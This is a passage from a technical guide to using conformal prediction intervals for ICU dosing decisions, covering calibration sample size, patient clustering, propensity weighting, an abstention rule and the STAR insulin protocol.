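The 95% coverage is an average over patients, and coverage in some groups can be much lower. Using the absolute error makes this worse because every patient's interval has the same width, whether their pressure is steady or erratic. Developers can instead divide each error by u(x), the model's estimate of that patient's standard deviation, which makes the interval f(x) ± q × u(x). With q equal to 2, the interval is 8 mmHg wide for a patient with an estimated standard deviation of 2 mmHg and 40 mmHg wide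 for one with an estimate of 10 mmHg.

Angelopoulos and Bates prefer to start from quantile regression where possible. In conformalised quantile regression, the score is

s = max{L(x) − y, y − U(x)}

where L(x) and U(x) are the predicted lower and upper quantiles. The score is positive if the outcome is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. The corrected interval runs from L(x) − q to U(x) + q, so a positive q widens it and a negative q narrows it.

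Suppose the predicted quantiles are 61 and 80. An outcome of 57 has a score of 4, and an outcome of 70 has a score of −9. If calibration gives a q of 2.5, the interval becomes 58.5 to 82.5. Before the correction, the lower end was just above the danger limit of 60, so the model would have recommended the lower dose. The lower end is now below the limit, so the model abstains.

This score limits the outcomes outside the interval to 5% in total, but all of them could be pressures below it. A team that wants at most 2.5% of outcomes below the interval can calibrate the lower end separately, with L(x) − y as the score and an error level of 0.025. With 199 cases, it would use the 195th smallest score.

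### How many calibration cases are enough

The 95% guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. In practice, a hospital calibrates once or rarely and uses the same q for thousands of decisions. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this makes the usual claim about small calibration sets misleading.

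In a test on classifying images of colon tissue with a target of 90% coverage, 19% of the ten-case calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. This is close to the theoretical probability of 19.7%. With ten cases, q is the largest of the ten scores, so coverage is below 85% whenever all ten fall in the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has probability 0.85¹⁰. The shortfall disappeared with 200 calibration cases.

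True coverage varies between calibration sets, following a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With n = 199 cases and an error level of α = 0.05, the distribution is Beta(190, 10), with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.015. If many hospitals each calibrated on 199 patients, about one in ten would have true coverage below 93%, and about one in 25 would have true coverage below 92%.

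A smaller error level requires more cases. With an error level of 0.01 and 50 cases, k is 51 × 0.99, which rounds up to 51, but there are only 50 scores. The only interval that keeps the guarantee is then infinitely wide. Kivaranovic, Ristl and colleagues (2020) note in *Conformal prediction intervals for the individual treatment effect* that this happens whenever α(n + 1) is below 1, so an error level of 0.01 requires at least 99 cases. With exactly 99, q is the largest error in the set, and a single mistyped blood pressure could determine the interval's width for every future patient.

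The table gives the results for four sizes of calibration set. The last column is the probability that the true miss rate is more than twice the error level.

| Error level | Calibration cases | Score used | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of more than double the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 19th (largest) | 4.8 percentage points | 13.5% |
| 0.05 | 199 | 190th | 1.5 points | 0.4% |
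| 0.01 | 99 | 99th (largest) | 1.0 point | 13.5% |
| 0.01 | 999 | 990th | 0.3 points | 0.5% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. That seems reasonable for an error level of 0.01, but a few hundred may be enough for 0.05.

A team must also fix the number of patients in advance. If it keeps adding patients and stops when the intervals look good, the ordinary guarantee no longer applies. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) develops a version whose expected coverage holds whenever the analyst chooses to stop, even if that choice depends on the data.

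### Why hourly records are not separate cases

A unit with 24,000 hourly records from 200 patients, or 120 each, may believe it has far more calibration cases than it does. If one patient's pressure sensor reads 8 mmHg too high, the model may make a similar error in all 120 of that patient's records. Those records are therefore not 120 independent pieces of evidence about how the model will perform on other patients.

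A standard formula for clustered samples divides the number of records by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per patient and ρ is the correlation between two records from the same patient. With m at 120 and a correlation of 0.3, the 24,000 records carry about as much information as 654 independent ones. The standard deviation of coverage is then about 0.85 percentage points, six times what the team would calculate by treating all 24,000 as independent.

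Dividing the records at random causes a worse problem, because it puts some of each patient's hours in the training set and others in the calibration set. The model has then already learned the peculiarities of the calibration patients, so its errors on them will be smaller than on new patients, and the intervals will be too narrow. The team should instead divide the patients, and keep all of each person's records, including readmissions, in the same set. A unit with 1,600 patients might use 1,000 for training, 300 for calibration and 300 for a final test.

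Calibration records from one patient are not exchangeable with a record from a new patient. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) instead assumes hierarchical exchangeability, in which patients are exchangeable with each other and records are exchangeable within each patient. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that this is weaker than assuming all records are exchangeable. The assumption is still doubtful in intensive care, because records from a patient's first hour in shock and last hour before discharge are hardly exchangeable.

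A simpler method is to pick one record at random from each calibration patient and run the ordinary procedure on those records. *Conformal Prediction* (2024), a review, notes that this doesn't require hierarchical exchangeability. With 199 patients it gives exactly the Beta(190, 10) distribution above, provided the patients are exchangeable. But the team discards most of its data, and the guarantee applies to one randomly chosen hour from a new patient's stay, so it doesn't ensure that 95% of the hours in each stay will be covered. The misses could be spread across all patients or concentrated in one patient out of 20, for whom every interval is wrong.

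### Calibrating for a dose that clinicians rarely chose

Splitting by patient does not address confounding. The calibration patients received the doses their clinicians chose, while the new patient will receive the dose the model proposes. The new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients only if the model proposes doses much as the clinicians did, in which case there would be little reason to use the model.

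Predicting a range of outcomes for a proposed treatment is easiest if chance decided who received which treatment. Kivaranovic and colleagues assume that assignment is independent of the patient's condition, as in a simple randomised trial. They calibrate separately within each treatment group, so each group needs enough cases. At an error level of 0.01, a model that chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, as the AI Clinician does, would need at least 2,475 calibration patients, 99 for each combination.

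They aim to produce an interval for the individual treatment effect, the difference between a patient's two potential outcomes. One of their methods subtracts the opposite ends of two outcome intervals. In the running example, MAP would be 58 to 82 at the lower dose and 64 to 88 at the present one, so lowering the dose would change it by between −30 and +18 mmHg. Because either 95% interval can miss the true outcome, the guarantee for the difference is only 90%. This interval is too wide to be very useful, and the overlap rule doesn't need it, because the team can test the interval for the lower dose directly.

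When clinicians chose the doses, developers can correct for their choices by weighting the calibration cases. The propensity is the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a given dose. Verhaeghe and colleagues weight each case by the inverse of its propensity, so that patients who received a dose unusual for their condition count for more. For a continuous dose, they also give more weight to patients whose dose was close to the proposed one. The share of each case in the weighted ranking is

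pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w)

where wᵢ is the weight of case i and w is the weight of the new patient. The developers add up the shares from the smallest score upwards until the total reaches 1 − α, and the score at that point is q. The new patient's own share counts as an infinitely large score.

Using the earlier table of mild and severe cases, suppose the team sets aside half of the low-dose patients for calibration, 245 mild and 5 severe. Mild patients had a 98% chance of the low dose, so each has a weight of about 1.02. Severe patients had a 2% chance, so each has a weight of 50. Each group therefore has a total weight of about 250. For a new severe patient, the total weight is 250 + 250 + 50 = 550, and the new patient's own share is 50/550, or 9.1%. The finite scores have only 90.9% of the weight, less than the 95% needed, so the interval is infinite and the model abstains. For a new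 mild patient, the share is 0.2%, so the interval is finite.

This is useful for a safety rule because the model stops recommending a dose when almost no similar patient has received it. Verhaeghe and colleagues caution that such an interval may be too conservative if the model does predict well for these patients, which only new data could show.

The tests used synthetic data, with 50 datasets of 5,000 cases per scenario. When confounding was heavy, standard conformal intervals were inaccurate at doses that few similar cases had received, while the weighted intervals kept their coverage. However, the full guarantee requires the true propensity, which developers working with hospital records have to estimate.

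Schröder and colleagues allow for error in that estimate. The user specifies a number M, and the method assumes that the estimated propensity is between 1/M and M times the true one. If M is 2 and the estimate is 4%, the method assumes a true value between 2% and 8%. They advise using prior knowledge to choose M cautiously. They say Lei and Candès (2021) had already provided a finite-sample guarantee with estimated propensities, but only for binary or discrete treatments.

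M allows for errors in estimating how clinicians used the recorded information, but Schröder and colleagues still assume no unmeasured confounding. If nurses lower the dose only in patients who look well, and nobody records how patients look, a larger M will widen the intervals without making the guarantee valid.

Schröder and colleagues also applied the method to 14,719 intensive care patients, predicting blood pressure after different durations of mechanical ventilation, with eight recorded confounders. The intervals were wider for durations that were rare in the training data. Intervals from dropout were narrower, which they take as confirmation that their method works. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what each patient's blood pressure would have been after a different duration, and a wider interval may still miss it.

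Computing time may also matter at the bedside. Schröder and colleagues' method solves a separate optimisation problem for each patient, dose and error level. Verhaeghe and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they estimated that it would take several years to run experiments that their own method finished in hours. The faster method has to recalibrate for any dose outside a list prepared in advance, which is less of a burden for drugs that staff adjust in fixed steps.

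### When the same patient needs another decision

These methods treat each dose as a single decision, but a patient in shock may need twenty doses a day. *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework* (Bose and Dempsey, 2025) gives a method for repeated choices between treating and not treating. It assumes that the propensity is known and that sequential ignorability holds, meaning unconfoundedness at every decision given the history so far. Both assumptions hold in the paper's main application, the micro-randomised trial, which randomises treatment at each decision.

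The coverage guarantee of a conformal prediction interval weakens as the data depart from exchangeability. Coverage is at least the target, 1 − α, minus a weighted average of distances. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the scores would change if the new case swapped places with one of the calibration cases. If every distance were 0.02, an interval with a 95% target would have coverage of at least 93%. A hospital normally can't measure these distances, so it can't calculate its own guarantee.

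A decision support system can try to reduce the coverage gap by giving more weight to calibration cases from similar times. Bose and Dempsey multiply the weight by 0.7 for each step away from the current decision, so a case ten steps away gets about 3% of full weight. In a simulation with 520 decisions, they reversed the treatment's effect after decision 500. Coverage then fell below the target with equal weights but was maintained with the decaying weights. Each step was a point in a person's sequence of decisions, and the method used 500 calibration people at each step. One patient's own past hours would not be enough, because with these weights they would count for fewer than three cases in total.

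Bose and Dempsey distinguish predictions for new people from predictions for later decisions about people already in the data. An intensive care unit needs both, because each patient is new on arrival but has recorded data by the evening. Bose and Dempsey tested only the first kind on real data, from 1,563 medical interns who were randomly assigned each week to receive phone notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or none. The 95% intervals for the effect on mood were almost six points wide on a scale of 1 to 10. Coverage was close to the target, but they could check it only against a statistical substitute because nobody can observe the true effect.

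The propensity in ordinary intensive care records is unknown, so this guarantee doesn't carry over to them. A unit could make it known by randomising between two noradrenaline doses whenever the clinician considers both acceptable, with ethical approval and a way for staff to override the assignment. Unrecorded differences between patients would then not have influenced the choice of dose in those decisions, and the unit could check how often the interval for each dose contained the MAP that followed. The trial would not cover decisions where clinicians would never accept both doses, so the intervals for those would still depend on assumptions that the unit can't test.

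## Writing the overlap rule and stating what it guarantees

Once a team can predict a range of outcomes for a proposed dose, it has to write down exactly when the model may recommend that dose. Let C(x, a) be the prediction interval for patient x under dose a, and let H be the dangerous range. The model recommends a only if

C(x, a) ∩ H = ∅

which means that no value belongs to both. Otherwise it abstains. H can differ between patients, for example with a higher limit after a brain injury, as long as it depends only on what the model knows when it makes the recommendation.

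The formula handles an infinite interval correctly, because such an interval overlaps any dangerous range and the model abstains. An empty interval is a problem because it has no values in common with H, so the model would recommend the dose. Conformalised quantile regression can produce an empty interval. If the predicted quantiles are 70 and 74 and q is −3, for example, the corrected interval would have to run from 73 to 71. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) reports that ordinary conformal prediction returned empty sets for a whole group of drug candidates, though only at a very lax error level of 0.8. The software should abstain whenever the interval is empty.

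### What the guarantee says

Suppose the model recommends dose a, the clinician gives it, and the outcome Y(a) falls in the dangerous range. The interval and the dangerous range have no values in common, so Y(a) must be outside the interval. Harm after a recommendation therefore requires a miss, and misses have a probability of at most α:

P(recommended and harmed) ≤ P(Y(a) is outside C(x, a)) ≤ α

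With α at 0.05, no more than 50 of every 1,000 decisions will, on average, end in a recommendation followed by a dangerous outcome. But those 1,000 decisions include the ones on which the model abstained. A clinician looking at a recommendation wants to know how often recommendations lead to harm, and for that we have to divide by the recommendation rate r:

P(harmed, given a recommendation) ≤ α / r

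If the model recommends a dose in 400 of the 1,000 decisions, all 50 misses could be among those 400. The upper bound on the miss rate among recommendations is then 0.05/0.4, or 12.5%.

| Recommendation rate | Bound on harm among recommendations, α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% |

The guarantee gets weaker as the model gets more selective, even though the true rate of harm may be falling. To promise at most 5% at a recommendation rate of 40%, the team would need an α of 0.02. That widens the intervals and lowers the recommendation rate, so the team would have to recalculate the bound.

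Harm reaches the bound only if every miss happens after a recommendation and lands in the dangerous range. If the interval had 95% coverage for every patient, no recommendation would carry more than a 5% risk, whatever the recommendation rate. The bound is 12.5% rather than 5% because conformal coverage is an average over patients. Jin and Ren point out that no method can guarantee coverage for every patient with finite intervals unless it makes assumptions about the distribution.

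### One-sided and two-sided intervals

In the running example (predicted MAP 70, standard deviation 6), the two-sided 95% interval extends below 60, so the model abstains. Since only low values are dangerous here, the team might prefer an interval that starts at the 5th percentile and has no upper end. This interval also contains 95% of outcomes, but it starts at 70 − 1.645 × 6, or about 60.1, which is just above the limit of 60, so the model recommends the lower dose.

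The patient's risk of falling below 60 is 4.8% whichever interval is used, but the two-sided interval allows a risk of only 2.5%, while the one-sided interval allows 5%. By Chow's reasoning, choosing the one-sided interval means counting an abstention as one-twentieth as bad as a dangerous fall in pressure, rather than one-fortieth. Documentation that mentions only "a 95% interval" doesn't show which choice was made, so the team should state an error level for each end. The margin is also small. With a standard deviation of 6.1, the lower end of the one-sided interval would be 59.97 and the model would abstain, so the team should expect borderline recommendations to change when it refits the model.

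If both low and high pressures are dangerous, the team can divide α into α₁ for the lower end and α₂ for the upper end. The probability of a recommendation followed by low pressure is then at most α₁, and the probability of one followed by high pressure is at most α₂. With limits of 60 and 95 mmHg, a team more worried about low pressure could allow 1% below and 4% above instead of 2.5% at each end. The predicted MAP would then have to be between 74.0 and 84.5 mmHg for a recommendation, instead of between 71.8 and 83.2 mmHg.

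These separate guarantees hold only if the team calibrates each end of the interval separately. Suppose the team instead calibrates both ends together, using the absolute error, and 10 of 200 outcomes fall outside the interval. Nine of the 10 are below it, because pressure sometimes collapses after a dose reduction but seldom surges. Coverage is still 95%, but 4.5% of outcomes fall below the interval rather than the 2.5% the team assumed. Separate calibration would move the lower end further from the prediction and the upper end closer to it.

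### How misses gather among the recommendations

The rule can cause the misses to fall mostly on recommended doses. In an invented example, a model is used for 1,000 decisions about lowering the dose. Half concern patients with steady pressure (a standard deviation of 4) and half patients with erratic pressure (a standard deviation of 8). The model predicts the averages correctly, but it uses the same q for everyone. For 5% of all outcomes to fall below the lower end of the interval, q must be about 10.5.

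| Patients | Predicted MAP | Lower end | Model's response | True risk of falling below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steady | 69 | 58.5 | Abstain | 1.2% |
| 500 erratic | 71 | 60.5 | Recommend | 8.5% |

The model recommends the lower dose for the half of patients who should not receive it. About 42 patients suffer a dangerous fall after a recommendation, which is 4.2% of all decisions, so the guarantee holds. The rate among recommendations is 8.5%, just under the 10% bound.

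Dividing each error by the patient's estimated standard deviation would fix this example, because the lower ends would become 62.4 for the steady patients and 57.8 for the erratic ones. But some of those estimates will be too small, which makes the intervals too narrow and those patients more likely to pass. The overlap rule treats an interval that clears the limit the same way whether the patient is safe or the model underestimates the patient's risk.

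Jin and Ren found the same effect in intensive care records. They predicted patients' length of stay using 3,000 calibration cases and 2,000 test cases, then selected the patients whose whole interval was below six days. At small error levels, these patients' intervals contained the true length of stay less often than they should have. The same happened when they selected patients with short intervals, a common way to identify confident predictions. They also cite an analysis of drug-discovery data by Jin and Candès (2023), in which more than 30% of the promising-looking predictions were wrong at an error level of 0.01.

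Selection can raise coverage as well as lower it. In some of Jin and Ren's drug experiments, ordinary intervals were wider than the selected candidates needed, and whether coverage was too high or too low depended on the conformal score. A team therefore can't know whether coverage among its recommended cases is above or below average without measuring it.

### Choosing among several doses

A dosing system usually checks several doses and recommends one that passes, such as the lowest. Coverage must then hold for the dose it chooses, and coverage for each dose considered alone doesn't guarantee this.

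Suppose the system checks five doses for each of 1,000 patients, using intervals with 95% coverage at every dose. At each dose, the interval wrongly clears the limit for 50 patients. If these are a different 50 patients each time, then 250 patients have a dose that looks safe but isn't. A system that searches for a passing dose can select that one, so up to 250 recommendations could be dangerous.

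The union bound covers this worst case. The probability that at least one of K intervals misses is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so if each has an error level of α/K, the chosen dose's interval misses with a probability of at most α. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction, and Jin and Ren suggest it for tests in highly risk-sensitive settings. With this correction, the rule recommends a dose less often. With one dose and a one-sided error level of 0.05, the running example needs a predicted MAP of at least 69.9. With five doses, the error level for each is 0.01 and the prediction must be at least 74.0. For the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, the error level would be 0.002, the prediction would have to be at least 77.3, and each combination would need at least 499 calibration cases.

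The union bound is often too cautious because the misses overlap. A patient who is unusually dependent on noradrenaline will probably fall below the interval at every reduced dose, so the same patients account for many of the misses. Joint calibration takes advantage of this. The score for each calibration patient is the worst error across all the doses,

s = the largest value, over all doses a, of f(x, a) − Y(a)

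and subtracting the resulting q from each prediction gives lower ends that hold for all the doses at once, with a probability of at least 1 − α. Unfortunately, hospital records contain only one Y(a) for each decision, so nobody can calculate this score from them. A team could use a patient simulator, but the guarantee would then apply to simulated patients.

A more practical remedy is to choose the dose before calibrating. The team fixes a rule that picks one dose per patient using only the model fitted on the training set, for instance the dose with a predicted MAP closest to 75. It then calibrates on patients whose clinicians gave the dose the rule would have picked, with weights to correct for how clinicians chose. The overlap rule tests only that dose. If the dose fails, the model must abstain rather than try another, because searching for a dose that passes would bring the problem back.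 As a result, the model sometimes abstains when another dose would have been acceptable.

### Methods that control errors among accepted cases

The bound α/r is safe but loose. Several methods are designed to give a stronger guarantee about the cases a model accepts, but they define errors very differently. Jin and Ren's JOMI recalibrates intervals after selection. It builds on conformal selection, an earlier method from Jin and Candès that tests whether an outcome is above a limit. StratCP, from Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, is used to decide when to act on a medical model's prediction. *SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies similar statistics to treatment recommendations for sepsis.

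| Method | What counts as an error | Where the error rate applies | Is the error patient harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule | A recommendation followed by an outcome in the dangerous range | All decisions, including abstentions | Yes |
| Conformal selection with a limit of 60 mmHg | A recommendation followed by a MAP of 60 or below | Recommendations in a batch | Yes |
| JOMI (Jin and Ren) | An outcome outside the interval; length of stay in the intensive care test | Selected patients | No, in their tests |
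| StratCP (Zitnik Lab) | A wrong diagnosis or survival prediction | Patients acted on | No |
| SAFER (Shen and colleagues) | A large disagreement between two models | Recommendations in a batch | No |

JOMI calibrates each selected patient's interval on a reference set of comparable cases. The software swaps each calibration case in turn with the new patient, and adds the case to the reference set if the selection rule would pick it in the new patient's place. When selection depends only on the patient's data, the reference set is the calibration cases that the rule would have selected. The overlap rule also depends on q, which comes from the calibration outcomes, but one swap moves q by at most one place in the ranking, so the calculation stays fast.

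In the example of steady and erratic patients, the reference set contains only the erratic ones. Their q rises from 10.5 to 13.2, and the lower end of their interval drops from 60.5 to 57.8. The new interval has the guaranteed 95% coverage among recommended patients, but it extends into the dangerous range, so JOMI doesn't by itself make the recommendations safe.

A team could apply the overlap rule again to the new intervals and withdraw any recommendation that fails. The 95% no longer applies exactly after this second selection, but a bound follows from the same reasoning. If r₁ is the share of decisions that pass the first check and r₂ is the share that pass both, the rate of harm among the final recommendations is at most α × r₁/r₂. With α = 5%, r₁ = 40% and r₂ = 32%, the bound is 6.25%, compared with 15.6% for the original bound at the same 32% recommendation rate.

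JOMI gives infinite intervals when the reference set has too few calibration cases. A hospital with 199 calibration cases and a recommendation rate of 5% would have only about ten in the reference set, so its intervals would be infinite at an error level of 0.05. Jin and Ren's proof assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so JOMI doesn't remove the problem that clinicians chose doses for a reason.

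Conformal selection can control the risk of harm directly. To check a new patient, the software counts the calibration patients whose MAP fell to 60 or below even though their predicted MAP was at least as high as the new patient's. It adds one to this count and divides by n + 1, where n is the number of calibration patients, to get a p-value. If the count is nine out of 999 calibration patients, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If the software recommends a dose only when the p-value is at most 0.05, the probability that a patient is both recommended the dose and harmed is at most 5%, which is the same guarantee the overlap rule gives.

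Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a batch of patients controls the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of recommendations that end in harm, counting a batch with no recommendations as zero. For 20 patients and a target of 5%, the software sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most k × 0.05/20, and recommends the dose for the k patients with the smallest p-values. If exactly eight patients have p-values of 0.02 or less and the others are all above 0.05, the software recommends the dose for all eight, because the eighth smallest p-value is at most 8 × 0.05/20 = 0.02.

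This advantage disappears when decisions are made one at a time, as most intensive care decisions are. With a single patient there is either one recommendation or none, so the false discovery rate is the probability of "recommended and harmed". Jin and Ren make the same point about a related measure, the expected share of selected cases whose intervals miss the true outcome. A large unit could assess all its patients together every hour, but then the model's decision to recommend a dose for one patient would depend on who was in the other beds.

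StratCP divides patients into those to act on and those to defer, and controls the false discovery rate among those acted on. For deferred patients, it produces prediction sets calibrated only on cases that it would also have deferred, since these tend to be harder than average. Zitnik Lab reports tests on eye disease and brain tumours. When used to select tumours with an IDH gene mutation under a 5% error limit, StratCP was wrong on 4.6% of its selections, compared with 9.6% for standard conformal prediction. When used to select patients who would survive at least 18 months, it was right for 95.4% of those selected, compared with 77.7% for the model's top prediction alone.

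In all of these tests, an error is a wrong prediction about the patient. The doctor's decision doesn't affect whether a tumour has the mutation, but a patient's MAP depends on the dose, so a treatment version would again need calibration patients who received the proposed dose. The method for deferred patients would still be useful in intensive care, because if the display shows the predicted range when the model abstains, that range should have the promised coverage among abstentions.

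SAFER seems closest to this guide's problem because it recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis and declines when its uncertainty is high. Shen and colleagues trained one network on measurements and clinical notes to predict what clinicians would give in the next four hours. They trained a second on survivors only, because they consider the treatment of patients who died less reliable to learn from. The uncertainty score measures how far the two networks' predicted probabilities differ. A recommendation counts as false if its score is at or above a cut-off, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false recommendations.

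This score uses neither the patient's outcome nor the treatment clinicians gave. If both networks agreed on a harmful dose, SAFER would count the recommendation as correct. Shen and colleagues write that the limit lets clinicians trust that the share of incorrect recommendations stays bounded, but that doesn't follow from what the method controls. It is also unclear why the score needs a statistical test, because running both networks on a new patient's record would show directly how much they disagree.

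The cut-off is also hard to choose. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted point at which the difference between two sets of probabilities becomes meaningful. With a cut-off of 0.1, SAFER accepted almost none of the eligible cases until they raised the permitted false discovery rate to 0.7. They also estimate that following SAFER's advice would reduce mortality, but the guarantee doesn't cover that estimate, which comes from a separate calculation on old records.

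### Comparison with maximising expected utility

The standard alternative in decision theory is to give every outcome a utility, weight it by the outcome's probability and choose the action with the highest average utility. The overlap rule does not use much of this information. It treats an interval that crosses the limit by 0.1 mmHg the same as one that crosses it by 20 mmHg, and it does not account for how bad the outcomes beyond the interval are.

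Suppose that after a lower dose, one patient has a 6% chance of a MAP of 59 and another has a 2% chance of a MAP of 40. Neither has any other dangerous outcome. With a one-sided error level of 0.05, the overlap rule abstains for the first patient and recommends the lower dose for the second. If a MAP of 59 has a loss of 1 and a MAP of 40 has a loss of 20, the expected losses from the lower dose are 0.06 and 0.40. If abstaining has a loss of 0.1, minimising expected loss means recommending the lower dose for the first patient and abstaining for the second.

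That is a serious weakness, though the calculation relies on knowing that the chance of a collapse is 2% and not 0.2% or 5%. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) explains when each approach makes sense. If forecasts are calibrated, so that events given a 2% probability happen 2% of the time, someone who wants the best average result should act as if the forecasts were correct. Someone who is risk-averse may instead want a floor, a utility that the result will reach with probability at least 1 − α. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if this person knows only a prediction set with that coverage, the best policy against the worst possible distribution is max-min, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome in the set is least bad.

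The overlap rule is a special case of max-min. Give a recommendation a utility of 1 if the outcome is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, and give abstention any value in between. If the interval includes a dangerous value, the worst case for recommending is 0, so abstaining is better. Otherwise the worst case is 1, so recommending is better. The result is the same for any value of abstaining between 0 and 1, so a team doesn't have to agree on one.

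This justifies ignoring probabilities inside the interval, but only for someone who wants a floor. It doesn't answer the objection about severity, because a floor that holds 95% of the time doesn't limit how bad the other 5% can be, and the patient with a 2% chance of collapse still gets the recommendation. In the theory of Kiyani and colleagues, the outcome also doesn't depend on the action, as when a doctor chooses a drug for a disease the patient already has. Dosing would fit the theory only if the "outcome" were the patient's MAP under every possible dose and the prediction set covered all of them at once, which brings back the problem of joint calibration.

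Kiyani and colleagues then design the prediction sets themselves to maximise the average floor. Their method gives more coverage to some patients and less to others, as long as the average is 1 − α. This may be efficient, but in intensive care some patients get less protection because protecting them would sacrifice more utility. They note that a team can require coverage within chosen groups, which would limit this disparity.

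Another option is to control severity directly. In *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use conformal risk control, which limits an expected loss instead of the share of misses. Their model lists drugs a patient may need. Each prescribed drug it leaves out gets a severity from 0 to 1, based on its distance from the nearest listed drug in a standard classification of medicines. With average severity limited to 0.25, the average on test patients was 0.244 and the lists averaged 16 drugs. When they applied the same limit to the worst quarter of each patient's mismatches, the lists grew to 41 drugs. Severity here measures distance from what clinicians prescribed, and Gu and colleagues say its relation to clinical harm needs more study.

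The same mathematics could control the severity of low pressure. Let the model recommend a dose only if the predicted MAP is at least 60 + λ. A recommendation followed by a MAP of y below 60 has a loss of (60 − y)/20, up to a maximum of 1, and every other decision has a loss of 0. Raising λ can only remove recommendations, so the total loss never increases, which is the condition the method needs. The team then chooses the smallest λ for which

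(total loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the permitted average loss

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new patient. With 999 calibration cases and a permitted average loss of 0.01, the total loss on those cases can be at most 9. Ninety cases in which blood pressure falls to 58 mmHg would reach that limit, as would only nine in which it falls to 40 mmHg.

The added 1 matters most when there are few calibration cases. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with 25 calibration patients, severity on the test patients exceeded the limit in 40% of repetitions without the added 1 and 13% with it. The average counts abstentions as zero loss, so the expected loss per recommendation can be 1/r times as high, where r is the share of cases that receive a recommendation. Calibration can only use cases in which clinicians gave the proposed dose.

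An expected-utility calculation also ranks the safe options, whereas the overlap rule only identifies the doses that pass. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the clinician every treatment that isn't clearly worse than the best. Its simplest method calculates a confidence interval for the average outcome of each treatment, finds the highest lower end, and keeps every treatment whose interval has an upper end at least that high. If three doses have intervals of 60 to 70, 66 to 72 and 50 to 64 on a scale where higher is better, the highest lower end is 66. The method keeps the first two doses and drops the third, whose interval reaches only 64.

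The set has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing a treatment that is best on average for patients like this one. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues acknowledge that it may also contain worse ones. The method doesn't ensure that any treatment in the set is safe, because a treatment with a good average can still have a dangerous range of individual outcomes. The system can combine the two methods by removing every dose that fails the overlap rule and then showing the remaining doses that aren't clearly worse than the best of them.

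Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues mention that a cautious clinician might always take the lowest dose in the set. For noradrenaline, this limits harm from the drug but gives the least protection against low blood pressure. Clinicians will often choose a dose for reasons that nobody recorded, and calibrating for one dose fixed in advance doesn't protect a patient whose clinician picks another. The union bound covers every dose in the set by limiting the chance that at least one of their intervals is wrong.

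## A working case: insulin dosing by predicted range

Nurses in two intensive care units, at Christchurch Hospital in New Zealand and Kálmán Pándy Hospital in Gyula, Hungary, have dosed insulin with a rule much like the overlap rule since 2011. They use STAR (Stochastic TARgeted), a tablet-based protocol that recommends how much insulin and feed to give a patient whose blood glucose is too high. Severe illness makes the body less responsive to insulin, and patients with high glucose die more often. But too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which is also associated with higher mortality. STAR predicts a range of glucose values for each treatment it considers, and accepts a treatment only if the predicted risk of glucose below 4.4 mmol/L is at most 5%. When a dose fails this test, STAR usually tries a different dose instead of abstaining.

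### One cycle at the bedside

Staff start STAR after two successive glucose readings above 8.0 mmol/L within four hours. Evans, Shaw and colleagues (2011), in *Pilot proof of concept clinical trials of Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control*, and Stewart, Chase and colleagues (2018), in *Nutrition delivery of a model-based ICU glycaemic control system*, describe the calculation that follows each reading:

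1. The nurse measures the patient's glucose and enters it on the tablet.
2. STAR estimates the patient's insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly insulin is lowering their glucose at the moment. It finds the value that makes a model of metabolism reproduce the recent readings, given the insulin and feed the patient received.
3. A second model, built from earlier patients' records, forecasts insulin sensitivity over the next one, two and three hours. STAR takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecast.
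4. For each combination of insulin and feed, STAR simulates glucose at both percentiles. High sensitivity gives the lower end of the glucose range, and low sensitivity gives the upper end.
5. STAR rejects combinations whose lower end is below 4.4 mmol/L. From the rest, it chooses one whose range best fits the target band, usually 4.4 to 8.0 mmol/L.
6. The nurse chooses when to take the next reading, from the intervals STAR offers, and gives the treatment for that interval.

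In the seven-patient pilot, STAR could choose from 12 insulin rates between 0 and 6 units an hour and 15 feeding rates between 30% and 100% of the patient's goal. Limits on sudden changes excluded some of the 180 combinations each time. Insulin could rise by at most 3 units an hour in one step but could drop straight to zero. If several combinations passed, STAR chose the one closest to the current treatment to save the nurses work.

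STAR searches through 180 combinations, but it derives all their predicted ranges from one forecast of insulin sensitivity. This largely avoids the problem of choosing among several doses, where the system can pick a dose because its interval is wrong. If the patient's sensitivity stays below the forecast 95th percentile, glucose stays above the lower end of the range for every combination. This holds only if the metabolic model correctly converts sensitivity, insulin and feed into glucose. If the model understates the effect of large doses, the ranges for those doses will be too high, even if the sensitivity forecast is accurate.

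### When a dose fails

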